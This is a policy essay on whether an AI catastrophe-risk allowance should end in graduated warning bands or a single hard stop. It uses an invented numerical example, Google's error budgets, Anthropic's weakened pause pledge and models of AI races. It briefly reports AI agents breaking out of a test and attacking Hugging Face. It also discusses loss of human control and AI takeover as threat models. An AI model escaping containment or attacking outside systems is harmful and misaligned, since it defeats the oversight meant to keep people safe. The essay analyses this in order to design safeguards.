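# Graduated Warning Bands or a Single Hard Stop as an AI Risk Allowance Runs Out

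## What a risk allowance is and two ways it can end

A risk allowance is the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may add over a stated period, such as a year. A regulator, or a group of developers acting together, would fix the total at the start. Training runs, releases and ordinary operation would each use some of it. The unused amount is the remaining allowance, and any risk taken beyond the total is overshoot.

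A cumulative risk allowance is still a proposal, and no AI developer or regulator is reported to use one. One of the two competing designs leaves developers free until the allowance is gone and then stops them, while the other tightens restrictions in steps as the remaining allowance falls. The choice between them depends on how developers behave when they can see a limit coming, and much of the evidence on that comes from other fields, such as fishing, banking and drug regulation.

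*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking the risk of an AI system while it runs, uses the similar term "risk budget" for the sum of the largest acceptable risks from the system's datasets, hardware and models. That budget limits one system's risk at a given instant, whereas a risk allowance covers the total risk that many developers have accumulated over months.

Whoever sets an allowance must also decide what counts as a catastrophe. Most work that estimates the risk defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but even that is hard to date because control could be lost in stages. These range from a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. It is easier to agree that a catastrophe has happened in the late stages, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene.

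### What counts against it

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of AI regulation, separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up each month the model runs.

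A good deal of risk arises before a model is released. Developers use their own unreleased models to write code and do research, and they test them in environments that can fail to contain them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wants companies to assess risk whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If an allowance counted only public releases, developers could take these earlier risks without using any of it.

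It is easier to forget that continued deployment also uses up the allowance. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start of the dangerous period still adds about 1.8% to the probability of catastrophe, even with the weakest model of the period in service. If the rule at zero forbids only new releases, the models already in use start producing overshoot the next day. The designer has to either reserve some of the allowance for them or extend the stop to models in service.

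An old model can also start to use more of the allowance without any new release, for instance when customers connect it to more of their own systems. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from bank regulation and proposes that a coordinator score each model by multiplying its training compute, autonomy and reach, and score it again whenever its reach changes. Reach has a small minimum value so that a very capable model does not score as risk-free merely because it is in a sandbox. The score measures exposure, not probability, so it could not be subtracted from an allowance as it stands, but an allowance would need a similar routine for reassessing models.

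### A cap per month and a cap on the total

The closest thing to a risk allowance in current policy debate is a monthly limit on risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers four ways to slow the leading American companies. Three target training, computing power or the models that companies use for research, and the fourth caps risk itself. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the risk that a company will create in a coming period, and a weighted average of the estimates would be the company's figure. The paper's example of a rule is "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

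The 1% comes from a worked example about which the group says it is highly uncertain. The group supposes that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the cap might lower that chance to around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month.

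Three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 54 without one is 0.99^54, or about 58%. That leaves about a 42% chance of catastrophe.

That figure depends on three assumptions. The first is that every company sits at exactly 1% every month, where the 1% is the chance of disaster given that none has happened yet. The second is that the three companies' risks are independent. If all three shared the same flaws and always failed together, the total would be 1 − 0.99^18, about 17%. The third is that the period lasts eighteen months, which is its length at full speed, even though the cap is meant to slow things down.

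The AI Futures Project also treats 1% as an average and would set the monthly maximum higher, because the early months should be safer than the late ones. Gan fits a model to the same example and gets a monthly ceiling of about 1.6% per company, for up to thirty months. If three companies stayed at that ceiling for all thirty months, the total probability would reach about 77%, slightly more than the 75% that the policy was meant to reduce. The companies in Gan's scenario avoid this by staying well below the ceiling most of the time, but the ceiling itself would allow it.

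All of this depends on a starting figure that is disputed. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats its calculations at 25%.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1% threshold "enormously high" in one sense, comparing it with the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition. Spread evenly over the hours of a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, and the failure here is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The group adds that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is advancing that fast.

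A monthly cap starts afresh each month, so a company that ran a 0.2% risk in March gets no extra room in April. The cap has no end date, so the total permitted risk keeps growing with the number of months and companies. A total allowance limits the sum but not the timing, and one reckless release could use most of it in a day. The AI Futures Project concedes that its monthly-cap scheme may give too little incentive for long-run safety research, because the assessors look only at near-term risk. A total allowance rewards such research, because making next year's models safer means that releasing them uses less of the allowance, provided that some is left.

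Older industries mostly set their risk limits as rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the aviation limit per flight-hour and a British nuclear limit per plant-year, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable. For frontier AI, the paper lists the accumulation of risk across the whole industry among the unsolved problems.

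### What safety policies count instead

Developers' current safety policies rarely contain probabilities. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a policy requires specified safeguards. OpenAI labels models "High" or "Critical", Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has its Critical Capability Levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which a company added protections because a model had crossed or neared such a level. In a recent case, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without a human directing each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards but includes no estimate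 of how likely a disaster is, before or after they are added.

Ziosi and colleagues describe capability in such policies as a loose proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on who tries to misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found none that expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. The closest any came was to set a threshold for severity. xAI's was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's was thousands dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, but neither company gave the probability it would accept.

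Some of those documents have since changed. Anthropic replaced the version scored by Stelling and colleagues in February 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August. The newer proposals are still framed in terms of capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds.

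A decent reason for this is that a test can show whether a model breaks into a well-defended network, but not whether it carries a 0.3% chance of ending human control. The AI Futures Project's scheme would need quantitative risk estimates, as would an allowance, and the project admits that the existing outside risk report it points to, by the evaluation group METR, contains none. But capability thresholds cannot be added up. Ten models above the same threshold set off the same safeguards ten times, and nobody keeps a total. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that where each company measures its new model against its own last model or a competitor's, the absolute risk can climb undetected.

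### The hard stop and the warning band

A trigger is the level of remaining allowance at which a rule takes effect. A hard stop has one trigger. Developers may do anything other laws allow until the allowance falls to that level, when they may no longer proceed.

A warning band is a range of remaining allowance in which set restrictions apply, stricter than those in the range before. The restrictions might slow the scaling-up of new models, add outside scrutiny or limit who can use a release. They might also impose a waiting period, a set time after training in which a developer may not use a new model to build its successors. A band edge is the trigger for moving from one band to the next. Bands usually also end in a stop, so the choice is about what happens before it.

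Either design also needs a rule for when to count the risk from a release. With a check beforehand, the developer submits an estimate of the risk, and the regulator refuses the release if the estimate exceeds the remaining allowance. With a count afterwards, the release goes ahead as long as any allowance is left, and the regulator deducts the risk once it has better information. The AI Futures Project insists on checking beforehand because it considers evaluation after the event useless when a single failure is irreversible. Counting afterwards also lengthens the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the moment the response to it lowers risk. But a check beforehand depends on an accurate forecast. If the regulator approves a release at 6 units and later revises the estimate to 9, the release has used 9 units of the allowance, so a working scheme would probably have to check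 first and correct later.

In either case, a year without harm restores none of the allowance, because each risk that developers took stays on the account even if it caused no harm.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They come from no regulator, developer or forecast, and they serve only to make the comparison concrete.

An allowance for one year starts at 100 units. Each unit is a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, so the whole allowance is a 1% chance. The AI Futures Project's example cap would let a single company run that much risk in a single month. Adding units together is accurate enough at amounts this small, since compounding 100 separate units gives 0.995%.

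Late in the year, 14 units remain, and three developers each have a model ready to test. A release uses 6 units if the developer tests for twelve weeks first and 10 units if it tests for four, because longer testing finds more faults that the developer can fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against picturing AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what the builders do. The gap between 6 and 10 units reflects this point. To keep the sums short, this example assumes that the units for a release cover all the model's later use within the year, that testing uses no units, and that the regulator has already set aside enough for older models.

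| When the regulator counts | All three test for twelve weeks | All three test for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Before each release | Two releases, 2 units left | One release, 4 units left |
| After each release, one at a time | Three releases, overshoot of 4 | Two releases, overshoot of 6 |
| After all three release at once | Three releases, overshoot of 4 | Three releases, overshoot of 16 |

With 14 units left, three careful releases use 18 and exceed the allowance by 4. Three hurried releases use 30 and exceed it by 16.

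A check beforehand prevents overshoot if the estimates are right, but it also stops developers before the allowance reaches zero. After one hurried release, 4 units remain, and even a developer that has tested for the full twelve weeks cannot use them. Each developer therefore has a reason to watch how soon the other two will be ready, and perhaps to rush, that is, to bring a training run or release forward, with less testing, to get in before a trigger.

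## The case for a single hard stop

A defender of the hard stop would argue roughly as follows. A single line is easy to state and check. It leaves developers little to negotiate over, because either some of the allowance remains or none does. Warning bands give them much more to negotiate over, and they will get the bands relaxed one by one until none constrains them. A regulator that wants to stay within the allowance should therefore put all its authority behind one stop.

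The conclusion also requires that the stop hold when developers reach it. This assumption is the hardest part to defend.

### One line that anyone can check

Outsiders can check compliance with a hard stop more easily than with graduated bands. In the worked example, a rival or a journalist checking a hard stop needs to know when the 100-unit allowance ran out and whether anyone has released a model since. With four bands, each with its own limits on scaling, testing and access, they need to know which band applied on which day and whether a particular release met its conditions. A developer can breach the band rules with less chance of being noticed, and can excuse the breach more easily.

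AI researchers disagree about how much this simplicity is worth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about AI that automates AI research, but they also covered red lines, meaning limits that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments" if anyone crosses them.

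The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with implementing them. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their own research. Five clearly preferred such measures to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. The sample of 25 is small and not random, since ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and one author devised the coding categories alone. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers hold them.

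The most direct objection to a hard stop is that it is difficult to draw a line that is both precise and closely tied to the danger. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" names the danger, but nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it. A score on a named benchmark is easy to check, but a model might reach the score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk", meaning the risk that AI systems will build ever better successors in a runaway process. Another participant worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. A scientist at a frontier company thought any threshold fixed in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

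The best reply came from a former frontier-company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A single crude rule will stop some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones. But no developer can get around it by arguing that its model is different, and everyone else can see whether the rule was applied. Warning bands have the same problem of precision, because every band edge needs its own definition.

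With a risk allowance, the imprecision is in the estimates of how much risk has been used. The stop itself cannot drift away from the danger, because it is defined as the point at which the permitted risk runs out. An outsider can check whether a developer released a model after the stop, but cannot easily check whether last month's release used 6 units or 9. Compliance with the hard stop is therefore easy to check only once everyone accepts the estimates.

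### What is left to negotiate

A trigger at zero is also easier to justify than one at any other level. If a government has agreed to a 1% chance of catastrophe over the year, permission ends at 1%, and a developer who wants to continue has to ask openly for more risk. The agreed limit doesn't determine where a warning band should begin, so a developer can ask for an edge at 25 units to be moved to 24, and later to 23, and each concession is so small that refusing it seems petty.

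Developers who can't move a hard stop could dispute the count instead. If 14 units remain and the assessors put a release at 15, the developer only has to persuade them to take off one unit. Defenders of the hard stop can reply that warning bands depend on the same count, so they invite the same arguments and add others about where the edges should lie and what each band should require. That is true, but the pressure on estimates of the last few units would be much greater under a hard stop, because they would determine whether a company may release anything at all.

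### Error budgets at Google

Software engineers already use a hard stop of this kind. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, give each service a target, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Developers may release new features until the resulting faults use up this budget, and then they stop.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rule for an imaginary mobile game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts changes and releases until the service is back within its target.

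Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure over that period. Suppose a faulty release takes a service down for 35 minutes on day 3. The team has 8.2 minutes left and can keep releasing. On day 20 a second fault takes the service down for 15 minutes. This brings the total to 50 minutes, 6.8 over the budget, so releases stop. On day 33 the first outage drops out of the 30-day window, the total falls to 15 minutes, and releases start again.

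During a freeze, the policy still allows the team to release security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs. The team must also stop work on new features and concentrate on reliability if its own code or procedures caused the overspending. It may continue working on features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases, load tests, or errors counted by mistake that affected no users. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

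Most of that second set concerns whose failures should count, as we would expect if a fixed line leads people to bargain over what gets counted. This happens even though a computer can log these failures to the second.

Google's engineers do not rely on the freeze alone either, and try to act before they reach it. Under Thurgood's policy, the team must investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget and give its root cause top priority. In the example above, the 35-minute outage would have triggered this requirement on day 3, more than two weeks before the freeze. The requirement is mild, because releases continue. Google Cloud (2018) describes the freeze as a last resort and a "drastic step", and suggests ways to avoid it, such as an explicit agreement to shift some effort from features to reliability.

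The error budget suits outages because outages are recoverable. A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* explains that 100% is the wrong target for almost any service, since each further gain in reliability costs far more than the last and users hardly notice it. Going 6.8 minutes over budget annoys some customers, and the team repairs the fault and learns from it. After a catastrophe there may be no team able to repair anything, so a rule that takes effect only once the budget is gone, though tolerable for outages, could be useless.

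An error budget counts actual failures rather than probabilities, and unlike a risk allowance, it recovers as old outages leave the measurement window. Freezing changes also works well for services because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's figure. After a stop on new AI models, though, the models already in service would continue to add risk.

AI developers also differ from teams at Google in having no shared executive who can settle disputes between them. A Google team that freezes its releases for two weeks loses little to other teams, but an AI developer that stops may lose its customers and its lead to a competitor that does not.

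### Do the intermediate steps wear away?

The claim that steps erode one by one is a prediction about bargaining, and the nearest thing to a test of it is Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised repeatedly since. The policy combined steps with a stop. As models became more capable, Anthropic would have to meet successive AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards, and it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

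The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several changes that loosened the policy. In October 2024 the company allowed six months of accumulated improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, and replaced a numerical testing buffer with more general requirements. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first put its third level of security into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to withstand.

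Anthropic said it made these changes because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and because the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks that the third level addressed. Each reason is plausible on its own, but according to the erosion argument, limits weaken through a series of changes that each have a plausible reason.

However, Anthropic also added thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. More importantly, it kept the third level. To meet that level, the company built classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have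 made its models so hard to trick into giving such answers. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and they did so because the work was a written requirement.

Karnofsky says the next level had no such effect. Its demands were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on approaches unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. This suggests that a company does more work toward a step its people can see how to reach than toward a severe demand further off.

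A defender of the hard stop can answer that the third level stayed in place because its safeguards placed little burden on the company. Anthropic (2026) supports this in its announcement of version 3.0, which describes the cost of those safeguards to the company as reasonable. Restricting scaling or deployment enough to lower the risk substantially would be a greater burden, and such restrictions might not last as long.

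### What happened to Anthropic's pause

The company also has to obey the stop. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), asks separately whether a company's safety policy would keep risk acceptable if followed, and whether the company will follow it. A hard stop at zero does very well on the first question. It does less well on the second, because the more there is to lose by stopping, the more reason everyone has to drop the stop when it falls due.

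Suppose breaking a public promise hurts a company as much as losing three months of progress. The company will accept a one-month delay to keep its word, but it will break its word to avoid stopping for a year. The actual cost of a delay is large. A startup founder told Field and colleagues in an interview that the leading laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that holding a model back is expensive.

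Written promises to stop are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies and for halting deployment in nine. Anthropic was included in both counts, but it withdrew its pledge two months later.

Anthropic's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy always allowed an exception, which later became broader, as Williams and Freund (2026) describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency",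 for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause in a close race against less careful rivals, which is when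 a stop would matter most. Anthropic lists three further versions issued by the end of May 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. One was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

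The company also pointed to a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard that would stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". These concerns stemmed from a collective action problem, since if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

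According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without a pause that might last years, or deployment restrictions that would have much the same effect. He did not think that Anthropic should pause alone. So the company, expecting an expensive stop, removed the requirement before it took effect.

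Williams and Freund argue that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to enormous costs or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. The same would go for a developer whose honest estimate would use up the last of its risk allowance. Bands also give developers this reason at every edge, but with less at stake each time.

Critics differ over whether Anthropic dropped a stop or never had one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He still thinks announcing the change early is better than silently breaking the promise later. He quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen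 times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to resist the sirens.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. A commenter on his post objected that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. If the commenter is right, the pledge was never a hard stop, and its removal is weaker evidence about whether real hard stops last. It would still be a reason to be wary of any stop that the people it restrains can rewrite.

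Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. Reporting high risk while going ahead will not have the same effect. Developers did pause parts of their work later in 2026, but by then Anthropic had dropped this pledge.

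Defenders of a hard stop can best reply that Anthropic's pledge was voluntary, bound only one company, and let that company judge when it applied. A regulator's stop would bind every developer in its jurisdiction at once. This would address much of the collective-action problem, because no developer would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying, though it could still fall behind foreign ones. Anthropic now recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers. But a regulator's stop would still depend on ambiguous measurements, and a government that has to halt a whole industry would come under far more pressure to give way than one company's board does.

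Outside enforcement would protect warning bands as well as a hard stop, because developers could not rewrite either one. The erosion argument then favours the hard stop only if regulators give way more readily on small restrictions than on large ones. Anthropic did the opposite when it gave up the pause, which it could not sustain, and kept the safeguards it could. However, one company's voluntary policy is weak evidence of what a regulator would do.

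## Why a known stop invites a rush

A hard stop can raise risk before it takes effect, even if the regulator enforces it without exception, because developers who see it coming have a reason to rush their releases. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the same worry about agreeing now to a pause later, in reply to the post *pausing ai asap is preferable to agreeing to pause at some*. The commenter wrote that AI companies might take the agreement as a signal to "borrow hard against future earnings", hire and buy computing power as fast as possible, and push capabilities as far as they can before the pause begins.

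The argument has five premises:

1. Developers can see the trigger coming.
2. Models released before the trigger may stay in use after it.
3. All developers draw on the same remaining allowance, so if one holds back, it leaves room for another.
4. A developer loses more by missing its chance to release than by hurrying.
5. Hurried releases carry more risk than careful ones.

### Three developers and 14 units

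The worked example satisfies all five premises, so it can show how strong the incentive to hurry would be. Three developers share the last 14 units of the risk allowance. A release uses 6 units after twelve weeks of testing, or 10 units after four weeks.

Suppose the regulator checks each release beforehand, takes applications in order of arrival, and draws lots when several arrive together. The allowance has room for two careful releases, which use 12 units, but not for a third. If all three developers test for twelve weeks, each has a two-in-three chance of releasing. A developer that tests for only four weeks applies eight weeks before the others and is certain to release. Its release leaves 4 units, too few for either rival.

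The table shows one developer's chance of releasing its model, depending on how long it tests and what its two rivals do. In the last two columns, the regulator counts each release afterwards, one at a time.

| Rivals | Check beforehand, test 12 weeks | Check beforehand, test 4 weeks | Count afterwards, test 12 weeks | Count afterwards, test 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
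| One hurries | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both hurry | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

When releases are checked beforehand, hurrying adds at least a third to a developer's probability of release, whatever its rivals do. The developer will therefore hurry if releasing a poorly tested model would harm it, through faults and lost reputation, by less than a third of what the release is worth. If all three developers hurry, one release uses 10 units and the other two developers get nothing. Each developer's chance of release falls from two in three to one in three, and the allowance covers one poorly tested model instead of two well-tested ones.

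The incentives change when the regulator counts releases afterwards, because three careful developers would all get to release. None of them gains by hurrying unless it expects a rival to hurry. But if they stop trusting each other and all release in week 4, before the regulator has counted any of the releases, the overshoot rises from 4 units to 16.

### When the premises fail

To time a release, a developer has to know roughly how much allowance is left and how quickly its rivals will use it. A published running total would show only how much is left. Some designs would make the trigger even harder to predict. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside agency build AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the probability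 of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months, and these estimates would trigger regulation. A developer could not see its rivals' records, so it could only guess when the trigger would come. A rush could still start, though, because a developer may hurry if it merely suspects that a rival will.

The second premise fails if the stop also covers models already in service, because an early release then earns a few weeks of sales rather than a permanent place in the market. But this discourages a rush only if the developer believes that the regulator will withdraw a product that millions of people use, which the developer may reasonably doubt.

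Sharing one allowance matters only when it is scarce. With 30 units or more left in the example, all three developers could hurry and still fit. Below 18 units, even three careful releases do not fit. Between those levels, everyone fits if everyone is careful, but a hurried release can still push a rival out. Competition for places therefore begins well before the allowance reaches zero. This competition would not arise in the same form under the monthly cap that the AI Futures Project suggests, because each company would have its own limit. That limit never runs out, so there is no last chance to get in. In Gan's model of such a cap, a company that reaches its ceiling slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research.

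People inside the AI companies believe that a company loses a lot by missing out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for government help in slowing development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Their statement is evidence that employees feel this pressure, but it doesn't measure how much a company would lose by delaying. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that companies could rush against public opinion, since their staff are divided over safety and most people dislike losing social status. The petition lends this some support, but its signatories asked for government action because they did not expect any company to slow down on its own.

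How much a developer loses by missing out also depends on how long it has to wait. If a new allowance starts each January, a developer that misses out in December loses a few weeks, while one that misses out in March loses nine months. Waiting could also leave more computing power for safety research. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. However, the company still reaches every milestone a year late, and Gan's model doesn't include the behaviour of rivals.

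Fear of the catastrophe itself might hold developers back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research proceeds at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms share the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is a race. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels only restraint is.

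Their formulas give a rough idea of how large the risk of disaster must be before firms prefer joint restraint. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, while advancing only as fast as safety research would raise them by 10%. Two firms whose capabilities start level with safety research would prefer restraint only if the risk from racing exceeded about 10% a year, which is the profit growth they would give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that a moratorium is in governments' own interest if losing control of AI would harm them enough.

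A risk allowance would probably be far too small for this fear to prevent a rush. In the example, hurrying one release adds 4 units, or a 0.04% chance of catastrophe. Even a developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe gives up only an expected 0.04% of its value by hurrying, while its chance of releasing the model rises by at least 33 percentage points. The developer ignores the danger to everyone else unless it cares about them or the law makes it pay.

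The last premise, that hurried releases carry more risk, is usually plausible but depends on testing being safe. The example assumes that testing uses no units, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If each week of testing used half a unit, the careful and hurried releases would each use 12 units in total, so hurrying would add no risk. A developer in a hurry might also cut training short and release a weaker model. Some of the risk comes from how far capability advances, so a smaller advance would partly offset the added risk from skipping tests.

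### Models of AI races

Researchers have modelled AI races for about a decade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) briefly reviews this work, citing a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. The most developed series is by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and their co-authors, who assume that unsafe developers move faster.

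*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the base model, in which companies race through a number of development steps. In each round, a company either pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1, or ignores them and moves at a higher speed *s*. Companies earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if companies tie. A company that always ignores the precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains, and the risk is proportionally lower if it ignores them only some of the time. A company may also be caught ignoring them and earn nothing that round. Over time, companies copy the strategies of more successful ones.

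Two unsafe companies finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of a setback. In a short race, the prize far outweighs the earnings along the way, so safety is better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, safety is better when the risk is above 33%.

Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is much higher, at *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the same example. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so its total across the two cases is three times as large. Between 33% and 78%, the companies would all be better off taking precautions but end up ignoring them. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma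 zone, and it grows as more companies join because a larger field is more likely to include one that ignores the precautions and wins.

Precautions do better in a long race, where companies care more about what they earn each round than about a distant prize. This suggests that a known stop could do harm if the last release before it becomes a valuable prize, because developers in a long race would suddenly find themselves in a short one.

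That is an inference, however, because these models have neither an approaching trigger nor a shared allowance. A race ends when a company reaches the goal, not when a regulator stops it. The setback falls on the company that took the risk and, in an extension, on the other racers too. For risks below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave unsafe developers alone because fast progress benefits the group. This advice does not apply to a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

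Their work on sanctions is more directly useful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe companies that can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. In the dilemma zone, this can reduce unsafe behaviour even if the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. When the penalty is harsh enough to bring both to a halt, safe behaviour wins throughout the zone. In the low-risk zone, though, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppresses fast development that the model treats as beneficial. Rewards that speed up safe companies avoid this problem, but in most of the dilemma zone they work no better than punishment, and often worse.

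Both results require the regulator to know how risky the technology is before it can choose a penalty. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement by penalising only companies that break a pledge to follow precautions. Companies may refuse to pledge, but rivals that would have followed the precautions under an agreement then ignore them too. The scheme reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without suppressing fast development where the risk is low.

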